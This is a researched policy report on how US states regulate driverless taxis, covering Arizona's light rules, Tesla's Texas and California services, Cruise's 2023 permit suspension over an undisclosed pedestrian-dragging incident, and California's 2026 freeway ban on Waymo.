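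Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its programme there that May. Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh, where its self-driving division had its headquarters. Arizona kept its general approach, other companies kept driving there, and in 2021 the legislature wrote the framework of the executive orders into law.

### The case for Arizona's approach

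Arizona's supporters deny that the state was careless. *How Arizona Is Driving the Future with Driverless Cars* (2025), published by the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, argues for "permissionless innovation", the principle that a new technology should be legal unless there is good reason to restrict it. On this view, Arizona already requires what matters, since cars must meet federal safety standards, obey traffic law and carry insurance, and the transportation department intervenes only when necessary. A single set of statewide rules also spares companies from negotiating with each city.

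The Goldwater Institute argues that delaying driverless cars makes roads less safe, because human drivers get tired, drunk and distracted. It says delay also harms people who can't drive and miss medical appointments because they have no transport. As evidence that the permissive approach works, it cites one company's 20 million driverless miles in Arizona by September 2024, with 78 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

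That company is evidently Waymo, and its history supports the Goldwater Institute's point. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, but it did not get permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco until August 2023. If it had operated only in California, it would have taken longer to gain experience carrying paying passengers without a driver.

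The safety figures are weaker support. Waymo had its own reasons to be cautious, including the money it had invested and the permits it was seeking in California. Its record is therefore poor evidence of how safely a less careful company would operate under the same light rules, and a less careful company had already operated in Arizona.

### Tesla in two states

Since 2025, Tesla has provided better evidence for a race than Uber did, because it sells rides in both California and Texas.

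Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. On 22 January 2026 it began carrying passengers without a monitor, in a single car at first, according to InsideEVs. Texas was not yet enforcing its authorization law. When enforcement started on 28 May, Tesla declared that its cars were Level 4, and Texas relies on the company's own declaration. Tesla had told regulators that most of its cars had only Level 2 driver assistance, and it has not explained how it arrived at the higher level for the Austin cars, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Both statements could be true, since the Austin cars may run different software and the level depends on the role the designer intends.

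In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla has used the same "robotaxi" label since July 2025 for cars whose human drivers use its driver-assistance software. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* calls this a chauffeur service, and Tesla runs it under an ordinary charter permit. The California DMV said in a 2025 statement, reported in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, that Tesla had held a permit to test with a safety driver since 2014 but had not applied to test without a safety driver.

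Tesla has barely used that testing permit. It has reported only 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016, and none since 2019, according to CBT News. The total is about 1 percent of the 50,000 miles the DMV now requires before a company can apply to test without a driver. Because a human drives, the Bay Area service does not have to file the reports that the Public Utilities Commission requires from driverless-taxi companies, a commission official confirmed to Electrek (2026).

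The likeliest explanation for why Tesla removed the human from its cars in Texas but kept one in California is the difference in rules. Texas let Tesla make that decision on its own judgment, while California would have required evidence first. A lack of demand can't explain the difference, since Tesla wants Bay Area customers, and neither can snow. Tesla's headquarters and Cybercab factory are in Texas, which might have led it to start there under any rules, but that would not explain why it ran a paid service in California without logging the test miles it would need to remove the driver.

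Tesla's system may not have been good enough to satisfy California, or Tesla may simply not have wanted to spend the time or disclose the data. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Texas never asked for the evidence that would show this.

Tesla has applied for permits elsewhere. In August 2026 Nevada approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to charge for driverless rides in the county that includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) gives Tesla's limit as 5,000 cars in the first 12 months and the others' as 1,000 each. The day before the vote, Popa's *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (2026) had reported a far smaller allowance for Tesla, with a speed cap of 45 miles an hour and no airport pickups. The official announcement also requires separate approval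 for airport trips. Evidently Tesla does not object to permits as such, and its problem with California may be what that state requires first.

### What the Texas register counts

Texas's new law also produced a public register of driverless vehicles. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reported the first official figures for Waymo and Tesla, and Quartz (2026) reported those for three smaller fleets. The later figures come from *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

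| Company | Vehicles on the Texas register, 28 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 577 | 1,321 |
| Avride | 317 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 47 | Not reported |
| Tesla | 42 | 1,507 |
| Zoox | 35 | Not reported |

In under six months, Tesla's Texas fleet grew from less than a tenth the size of Waymo's to the largest in the state. Tesla kept adding cars after that, and by 29 November it had 1,107 two-seat Cybercabs registered there, up from 773 twelve days earlier, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026).

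These numbers overstate how much driving Tesla does. Companies maintain the lists themselves, and a car can be listed without having carried a passenger. Hale notes that riders had logged only 518 of the Cybercabs. Tesla's mileage was also low for the number of cars it had registered. Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars across the country in May, and they averaged about 1,000 driverless miles each per week that spring. At that rate, fewer than 600 cars could have driven the 558,000 miles that Tesla's cars covered in their best week up to mid-October. Many of Tesla's registered cars were probably new, idle or waiting for a service to open in Dallas.

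Waymo's Texas fleet also more than doubled after enforcement began. The authorization requirement did not drive companies away, which is unsurprising given how little the state requires.

### Why Texas added a rule

Texas's motives for tightening its rules, even slightly, are hard to read.

The statement of purpose attached to Senate Bill 2807 gives no reason for the bill's rules on automated vehicles. It concerns trucking companies that want to fit safety equipment without turning their contractors into employees, and it never mentions driverless cars. It does not cite a crash or another state's experience, which would have been evidence that the state had learned from experience.

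The governor's office reviewed the resulting permit rules for their effect on competition, because application requirements can keep companies out of a market. Gunnels (2025), in *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*, approved the rules for that office and described the signature requirement as a minimal burden. No one responded to a 30-day call for comments. The motor vehicle department had already changed its draft after informal feedback, so companies may have given their views by then. The review shows that the state was considering the effect on business even as it added a safety rule.

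Voters may push states toward stricter rules. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Houston tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way in March 2026, and that another drove into floodwater in April. These incidents came too late to have prompted the 2025 law, but they could affect what Texas does next. A June 2026 poll described by Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, found that Texans supported driverless vehicles and wanted stronger safety standards for them. Legislators who loosen the rules to win jobs may have to answer to voters for later incidents, a pressure that the race view tends to leave out.

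### The companies that stayed in California

Most driverless driving has not moved to the permissive states. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, about seven times Tesla's best week. Waymo's services in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix each covered more miles a week than Tesla's entire network. Only about one in seven of Waymo's cars was on the Texas register in May 2026.

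Waymo stayed in California despite the state's strict rules, though it also expanded into more lenient states. It logged more than 13 million test miles and collected seven regulatory approvals in California between 2014 and 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*.

A newer service also planned to start in California. In June 2026, less than two months after the state adopted its tougher rules, Uber announced plans for Houston with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro. Gil (2026), in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*, reports that the service would open in the Bay Area later in 2026 and in Houston, its second market, by mid-2027. If the partners had mainly wanted to avoid scrutiny, they would have started in Houston.

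Companies have even gone to the District of Columbia, where they can't yet operate without a safety driver. Ahsan and colleagues list Waymo and Zoox among the companies authorized there. The companies presumably expect the rules to change and want to be ready in an attractive city when that happens.

### Separating the rules from everything else

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the law, because companies choose cities for other reasons too. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Lucid all have their headquarters in the Bay Area, so they might accept California's permit process to test near their engineers. Phoenix has light rules, but also dry weather, wide straight roads and a large population.

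A good statistical study would compare places with different rules but similar weather, road layouts, market size and distance from the companies' engineers, or follow companies' behaviour before and after a state changed its law. Either approach would have little data, because only a handful of companies run driverless fleets and each has opened in relatively few cities. Large companies also dominate the totals, so a single decision by Waymo could make a law seem to attract or deter companies.

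A few cases still help to separate the causes. Wyoming doesn't regulate driverless cars and only encourages companies to notify the state before they arrive. But the big taxi services began in places such as Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people and hard winters, so complete freedom from state rules is not enough to make up for a small market and bad weather.

Bad weather does not always deter companies, which tested in Pittsburgh despite its snow and steep, irregular streets. According to The Regulatory Review, William Peduto, then the city's mayor, said that companies looked for clear rules and for local officials who already knew the technology. Pittsburgh had spent years accommodating tests near Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. But Pennsylvania's requirements were also light, so we can't tell from Pittsburgh whether companies would have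 accepted heavy ones.

Trucks provide stronger evidence that law matters, because until April 2026 California did not allow companies to test driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds on its roads. Texas became a testing ground for them, and some now run there without a backup driver, according to *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026). Texas also has long, busy freight routes and little snow, so it would have attracted some testing anyway. But California's rules kept heavy driverless trucks out regardless of how much freight the state had. If companies now start testing them there under the new permits, that would suggest the ban had been what kept them away.

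On this evidence, companies leave states that ban them but mostly stay in states that require a permit, at least if they have a good safety record and plenty of money. A demanding permit has more effect on companies that lack safety evidence or would rather not show it. These companies have the strongest reason to start in states that don't ask for it, so even if few companies ever leave a strict state, the most permissive states can end up with the least tested cars and the least information about them.

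## What did suspending Cruise's permits achieve?

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended the permits that let Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, operate cars without a human driver. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors gave up the taxi business less than fourteen months later. The case is the best available test of what withdrawing a permit can do, because no other American driverless-car company has lost so much after a regulator's order.

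### The August vote

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Cruise could already offer free driverless rides across the whole city at all hours (CPUC, 2023). Until then, it could charge for driverless rides only in parts of the city and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

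San Francisco's emergency services had asked the commission to wait. The fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars getting in its way, most of them since May, according to Mission Local (2023). It filed them as "unusual occurrences" until June, when it created a separate category for them. Three days before the vote, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) presented the problem to the commission in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, including the question of how quickly companies should clear a car that blocks an emergency crew. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, said it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles". In a second article, Mission Local (2023) reported that she had complained that the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. The department had to piece together a count from firefighters, bus drivers and members of the public.

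CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's request, explains why these complaints carried so little weight. The commission's staff checked that Cruise had a reasonable passenger safety plan, covering, for example, how riders find the right car and reach the company during a trip. The commission's rules set no standard for how well the cars had to drive, because the commission considered that the DMV's responsibility. It also declined to cap the number of cars. The city had used emergency calls to count 92 unplanned stops in the last seven months of 2022, the large majority involving Cruise. The commission called the incidents the city reported concerning but considered them too anecdotal to change its decision.

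The city had also calculated that Cruise's cars were involved in injury crashes much more often than human drivers. The commission fairly objected that the figures covered only about 790,000 miles. At the human rate used earlier, an ordinary driver would have about two injury crashes in that distance, so chance could easily change the result. But the same shortage of data meant that nobody could show the cars were as safe as human drivers, as Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged on the day of the vote. Under the commission's rules, that uncertainty counted in the company's favor.

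A week later, a Cruise taxi carrying a passenger entered a junction on a green light and collided with an emergency vehicle running a red light. The passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to the Associated Press' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The City of San Francisco asked the commission to put its approval on hold. Halving the fleet reduced the opportunities for a crash, but the remaining cars still ran Cruise's software, which had a fault that nobody had yet noticed.

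### What the car did on 2 October

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car travelling at about 19 miles an hour. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7 miles an hour according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

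Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators. It filed both reports with the commission the following January (Cruise, 2024).

Exponent traced the second movement to a chain of errors. The car tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided, but tracked her only intermittently as she tumbled. After an impact, Cruise's software used the last known positions of nearby objects to work out where the car had been hit. The laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision with a person, but it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but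 the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. It moved off less than a tenth of a second after first stopping.

The car stopped the second time because one of its wheels was turning at a different rate from the others and the software treated this as a fault, not because it had found the woman. It might otherwise have gone as far as 100 feet, according to a timeline by Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. A camera on the car's left side had the woman's legs in view the whole time.

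Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver probably could not have either. But an attentive human would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Exponent used data that Cruise supplied and did not review the company's wider approach to safety.

Regulators normally want a driverless car in trouble to get out of traffic. Many of San Francisco's complaints that summer were about cars that stopped in a lane and stayed there. If Cruise had programmed its cars to stay stopped after every bump, this one would not have dragged the woman, but the fleet would have blocked more streets. The safe response depends on whether somebody might be under the car, which Cruise's software could not reliably determine.

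### Why the permits missed the fault

More test miles would probably not have exposed this fault. Cruise said this was the first crash in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. If such a collision happens about once in five million miles, a company has roughly a 1 percent chance of seeing one in a 50,000-mile test phase like those California now requires. Even then, the fault would appear only if the person landed where the sensors could no longer detect them.

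Engineers could have found the problem with a dummy on a test track if someone had asked what the car does after it hits a person and can no longer detect them. Writing a safety case should prompt this kind of question, but California did not require one until 2026.

The commission's review could not have caught the fault either, because the review concerned passengers and the victim was a pedestrian. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) points out that the DMV and the commission have overlapping jurisdiction over driverless cars. The overlap had worked badly in August, when the commission heard the evidence about how the cars behaved on the street and then deferred to the DMV on whether they drove safely.

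### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, a Cruise manager posted an internal message that the car had driven on after stopping. In total, 109 employees attended two early meetings that covered this second movement. Cruise then briefed NHTSA at 10:30 and the DMV at 11:30, but no one from Cruise pointed out at either briefing that the car had dragged the woman.

Cruise and the DMV disagree about what the officials saw. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that they had played a full 45-second version, though over a bad internet connection, but one remembered it as the DMV did. An examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably at least tried to play the full video, planning to let it "speak for itself" and then answer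 questions. The firm said the dispute didn't matter, because Cruise should have told the officials about the dragging in words. Some employees also said they had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

That afternoon Cruise showed the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, and this time the connection held. They asked to see it again several times. When one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise confirmed that it was. Cruise's head of government affairs regarded the city's transport agency as an adversary, and wrote that its official was "only capable of looking for fault on us". The city had no power over Cruise's permits, but on the first day its officials had uncovered the most important fact about the crash.

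The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, unnamed in its order. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for the full footage. Three days later Cruise instead played a longer compilation, without the camera angles that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day, ten days after the first meeting.

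The delay kept the faulty software on the road. According to Luu, on 3 October Cruise's safety and engineering staff raised the idea of grounding the fleet, but the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. The DMV could not overrule that decision because it didn't know about the fault. After receiving the footage, it took another eleven days to act, so Cruise's silence accounts for only about half of the three weeks that the cars kept running in California.

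### The order and its terms

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit because it found the cars unsafe: the second movement had increased the risk of further injury, and the cars might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose that movement, which made it harder for the DMV to judge the cars' safety. The order described the omission and its effect without accusing Cruise of lying on purpose, so the DMV could act without first establishing intent.

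The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit on the same day, but not its permit to test with a safety driver, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The suspension had no fixed length. Cruise could request a hearing, which the DMV had to hold within 21 days, but the request would not delay the suspension. The police could impound any car that Cruise ran in violation of the order. Under the commission's rules, losing the DMV permit also automatically suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Unlike a company in Texas, Cruise had to stop running driverless cars before proving it had fixed the problem.

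To get its permits back, Cruise had to answer a list of questions from the DMV. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary, it had to explain the cause of the crash, show how it had tested its changes, and update its analysis of hazards to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A software fix alone would not have been enough, because Cruise also had to explain why it had not initially shared complete, unedited data, say what it had changed to prevent this from happening again, and give the DMV everything it had given NHTSA.

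Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every state, though California's order applied only in California. On 2 November, about a month after the crash, it filed a recall of 950 driving systems with NHTSA. Cruise had by then written an update that would have kept the car still after the collision, and it promised to install the update on its driverless fleet before restarting. The suspension probably hastened the recall, but NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October, eight days before the DMV acted, so the recall can't be credited to California alone.

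### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and shown it to the city the same day, which Cruise would have been unlikely to do if it meant to hide something from the DMV. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed Cruise's car for the first collision.

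That finding is limited because Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients, and the firm did not interview any of the officials who said Cruise had misled them. In November 2024 Cruise also admitted a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned a written report, filed the day after the crash, that omitted the dragging even though NHTSA required details of what happened after impact. A follow-up report also omitted it. Cruise had left both reports largely to a paralegal, with little supervision from its lawyers.

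Both findings can be true, because Quinn Emanuel mostly judged the meetings and the charge was about a document. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial. Still, after the admission, it is hard to blame everything on a bad internet connection.

Luu suggests that Cruise behaved as technology companies normally do, and was probably more open than most large ones would have been. Industries with a long history of fatal accidents expect companies to volunteer bad news, but Cruise followed the habits of the technology industry. If Luu is right, other software companies, including those that build AI agents, are likely to make the same mistake when they first need a licence.

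### The penalties

Four authorities penalized Cruise. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise also had to submit a plan for improving its reporting, according to CarPro. Cruise first offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the amount of their eventual settlement.

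| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and a plan to correct its reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000, a safety compliance programme and three years in which they could revive the charge |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, so the fines could hardly have changed how the company behaved. The suspension could have changed it, because it stopped Cruise from selling driverless rides in its main market and paused its plans to expand there.

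Cruise's management changed quickly. The company accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions, created the post of chief safety officer, and announced that nine people had left in December 2023 because of its response to the crash. The chief executive had already left. Cruise also cut about a quarter of its workforce in December.

### The end of Cruise

In the spring of 2024 Cruise put cars back on the road in Phoenix, first with people driving them and then with safety drivers supervising the software. It later did the same in Dallas and Houston, and in the autumn it returned to the Bay Area with people at the wheel. It had not resumed driverless taxi service anywhere when General Motors announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding the business. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build up a taxi service. It moved the technical work into driver assistance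 for its own cars.

On one reading, this shows that the permit system worked. The DMV took unsafe cars off the street in a day, Cruise repaired a dangerous fault across its whole fleet, and the managers who had mishandled the disclosure left. The DMV told Cruise how to get its permits back and let it keep testing with safety drivers in the meantime, so the suspension itself did not close the company. General Motors then made a commercial decision about a business that had lost money for years and was falling behind Waymo.

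The opposite reading is that California destroyed a company over a crash that a human driver had started. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, made roughly this argument to the DMV's director on the morning of the suspension, asking whether the department really wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident". Cruise had a fix within weeks. If its cars were safer than human drivers overall, keeping them parked may have caused more injuries than it prevented. The suspension also removed Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. Because it had no time limit, General Motors had to keep funding Cruise without knowing when the company could earn money again.

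Vogt's argument was a weak defence, because the DMV suspended Cruise over what the car did after the first collision and the company's failure to disclose it. Whether the cars were safer than human drivers is a harder question to dismiss, but the DMV could not answer it with the data available in 2023. It had also just found that it could not rely on Cruise to report a serious failure.

The penalty for hiding a fault also has to be heavier than the penalty for admitting one. Suppose a company that reports a fault is suspended for two months, and regulators discover half of the faults that companies conceal. Companies that conceal faults will then spend less time off the road, on average, unless those caught are suspended for more than four months. In California, Pony.ai had lost its driverless permit after its 2021 crash, so Cruise might well have been suspended even if it had described the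 dragging on the first morning. A short suspension for the fault and a longer one for not disclosing it would therefore have been reasonable.

It is much less clear that the suspension caused Cruise to close. General Motors might have kept the company going if the cars had returned to service within a few months, or it might have given up anyway once it saw how far ahead Waymo was. The closure is therefore poor evidence for either reading. The recall and the management changes are better evidence that the sanction worked, because they came within weeks and addressed what had gone wrong.

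California's rules changed much more slowly than Cruise's software. San Francisco's fire department complained about stuck cars and emergency zones before the August 2023 vote, but the DMV's rules didn't address those complaints until 2026. The DMV can now restrict a permit, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo from freeways. In August 2023, it needed Cruise's agreement to shrink the company's fleet.

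Restricting Cruise's permits might not have been enough in October 2023. The fault could have injured someone on any street with pedestrians, so the DMV had no obvious type of road to close to Cruise's cars. It would also have had to rely on Cruise to say where the cars were dangerous, three weeks after Cruise had left out of its account of a crash that its car dragged a pedestrian.

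## Did a narrower restriction work better on Waymo?

In Waymo's case, the California DMV did have an obvious type of road to put off limits, because the company's driverless taxis kept driving into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred the taxis from the state's freeways but let the rest of the service continue, using a power it had adopted less than seven months earlier.

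### The power to restrict, and police notices

Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's driverless cars drive, and how many the company runs. A restriction therefore usually shrinks an operating domain the DMV already approved. A regulator may hesitate to suspend a company's whole driverless business over a fault that has not hurt anyone. A restriction costs the company less, so the DMV should be more willing to act early.

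Police could not easily ticket a car with nobody at the wheel, but the same rules now let them issue a notice to the company instead, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company also risks a restriction or a suspension if its cars fail to follow an order to leave an emergency zone.

One notice will have little effect on a company with thousands of cars. The notices may be more useful as records, because police officers write them rather than the company. They should be harder to dismiss as anecdotal than San Francisco's counts of stuck cars were in 2023, although they will only cover violations that an officer sees.

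### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo described the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed on 2 July. The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

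On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo said its software had failed to recognize the zone or had prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of it. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) wrote that week that a Waymo had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops".

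The committee met the next day and limited freeway driving again. Waymo paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In June it decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive themselves on freeways, and began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to recognize construction zones more reliably, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and let its remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a closure.

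Accounts differ on when Waymo's cars returned to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. A day later, Barmann (2026) still expected it in the Bay Area within days in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. Waymo may have started in June with a few cars or without public passengers, which would reconcile the dates.

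### The November order

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

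*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, presumably including the cars on US 101. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

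| Dates in 2026 | Cars entering closed freeway lanes or zones | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo limited freeway driving and changed its procedures |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updated its software |
| 9 November | 3 | The DMV barred driverless freeway driving two days later |

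The DMV changed both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were working. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

The DMV acted against Waymo six days after the US 101 incident, before anyone was hurt, whereas it took 22 days to act against Cruise after a woman had been dragged under a car. The milder sanction probably made it easier to act quickly, though the DMV also had the May incidents as evidence, and nobody was disputing what the cars had done. The order took effect on 11 November, but the DMV did not announce it until 17 November, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

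### What Waymo could still do

Waymo's taxis kept running on city streets, where the company says it provides more than half a million trips a week nationwide. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) notes that Waymo could also keep testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, because the order covered only driverless operation and testing. Unlike Cruise, Waymo kept most of its income while it worked on the repair, so its owner had much less reason to give up on the business.

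The ban hurts Waymo's business, and it may also expose passengers to slightly more risk in order to protect road crews. Some passengers now take longer trips on city streets, which have more injury crashes per mile than freeways. The ban can still be the right choice, since a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several people who never agreed to ride in it. If the ban lasts long, though, the DMV should compare the two risks, starting with Waymo's mileage and crash data.

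### Why the pause spread to other states

Reporters disagree on how many cities Waymo serves. Paoletto counts 15 cities and Potter 15 metropolitan areas, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, cites the company for a count of 13 operating areas. The counts may differ because some reporters count neighbouring cities separately. This doesn't affect the freeway case, because Potter and Aguilar Prieto name the same five places with freeway service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

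California's order did not apply in the last three, but Waymo paused freeway rides there too, saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance". It had practical reasons. A fault in the driving software was unlikely to be limited to California, and the first known cases had been in Arizona. If a Waymo had hit a road worker in Phoenix after California's finding, the company would have struggled to explain in court why it had continued the rides.

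On 19 November, Waymo also filed two recalls with NHTSA. According to Rivers, each appears to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles nationwide. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no permanent fix as of 30 November, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. That restriction, which began as one state's order and the company's own choice, was now part of a federal recall.

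The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces it to a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing the update for this problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

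Cruise had also stopped its driverless cars everywhere after California suspended it, so California's orders have now twice affected driverless cars in other states. This helps states such as Texas, which cannot act as quickly. But it works only for companies that operate in California and care about their standing there. California has no driverless Tesla service to restrict, so other states would get no such warning about Tesla's software.

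### Did the cars return too soon?

The DMV's spokesperson said the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed 18 May, but he did not say who had imposed the restrictions. In its recall filing, Waymo attributes the spring limits to its own committee and mentions no DMV review before the cars went back. If the limits were purely voluntary, Waymo could lift them on its own judgment, because California does not require a new application for new software.

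Waymo put little evidence on the federal record to support its return to freeways. In the first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without explaining either. The July version describes what the new software was supposed to do but gives no test results. Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after the first installations. It may have tested the update thoroughly in simulation and on closed tracks before then, but nobody outside the company could check this from the filing.

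How much the June update helped is still unclear. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later recall covers 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But the fleet had grown by then, and Waymo had limited its freeway driving for part of the spring. If the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the update may have cut the rate per mile substantially. Waymo knows the mileage, and the DMV should ask for it before deciding whether to lift the ban.

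Requiring more miles would be a poor test, though. The earlier calculation of test miles assumes that crashes happen independently, but these incidents came in clusters of five on one day, seven on another, and three on each of two more. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so seven cars entering one work zone would be closer to one failed test than to seven. Similarly, a thousand cars correctly passing one well-marked closure would be weak evidence of how they would handle a gap in the cones or a fallen sign.

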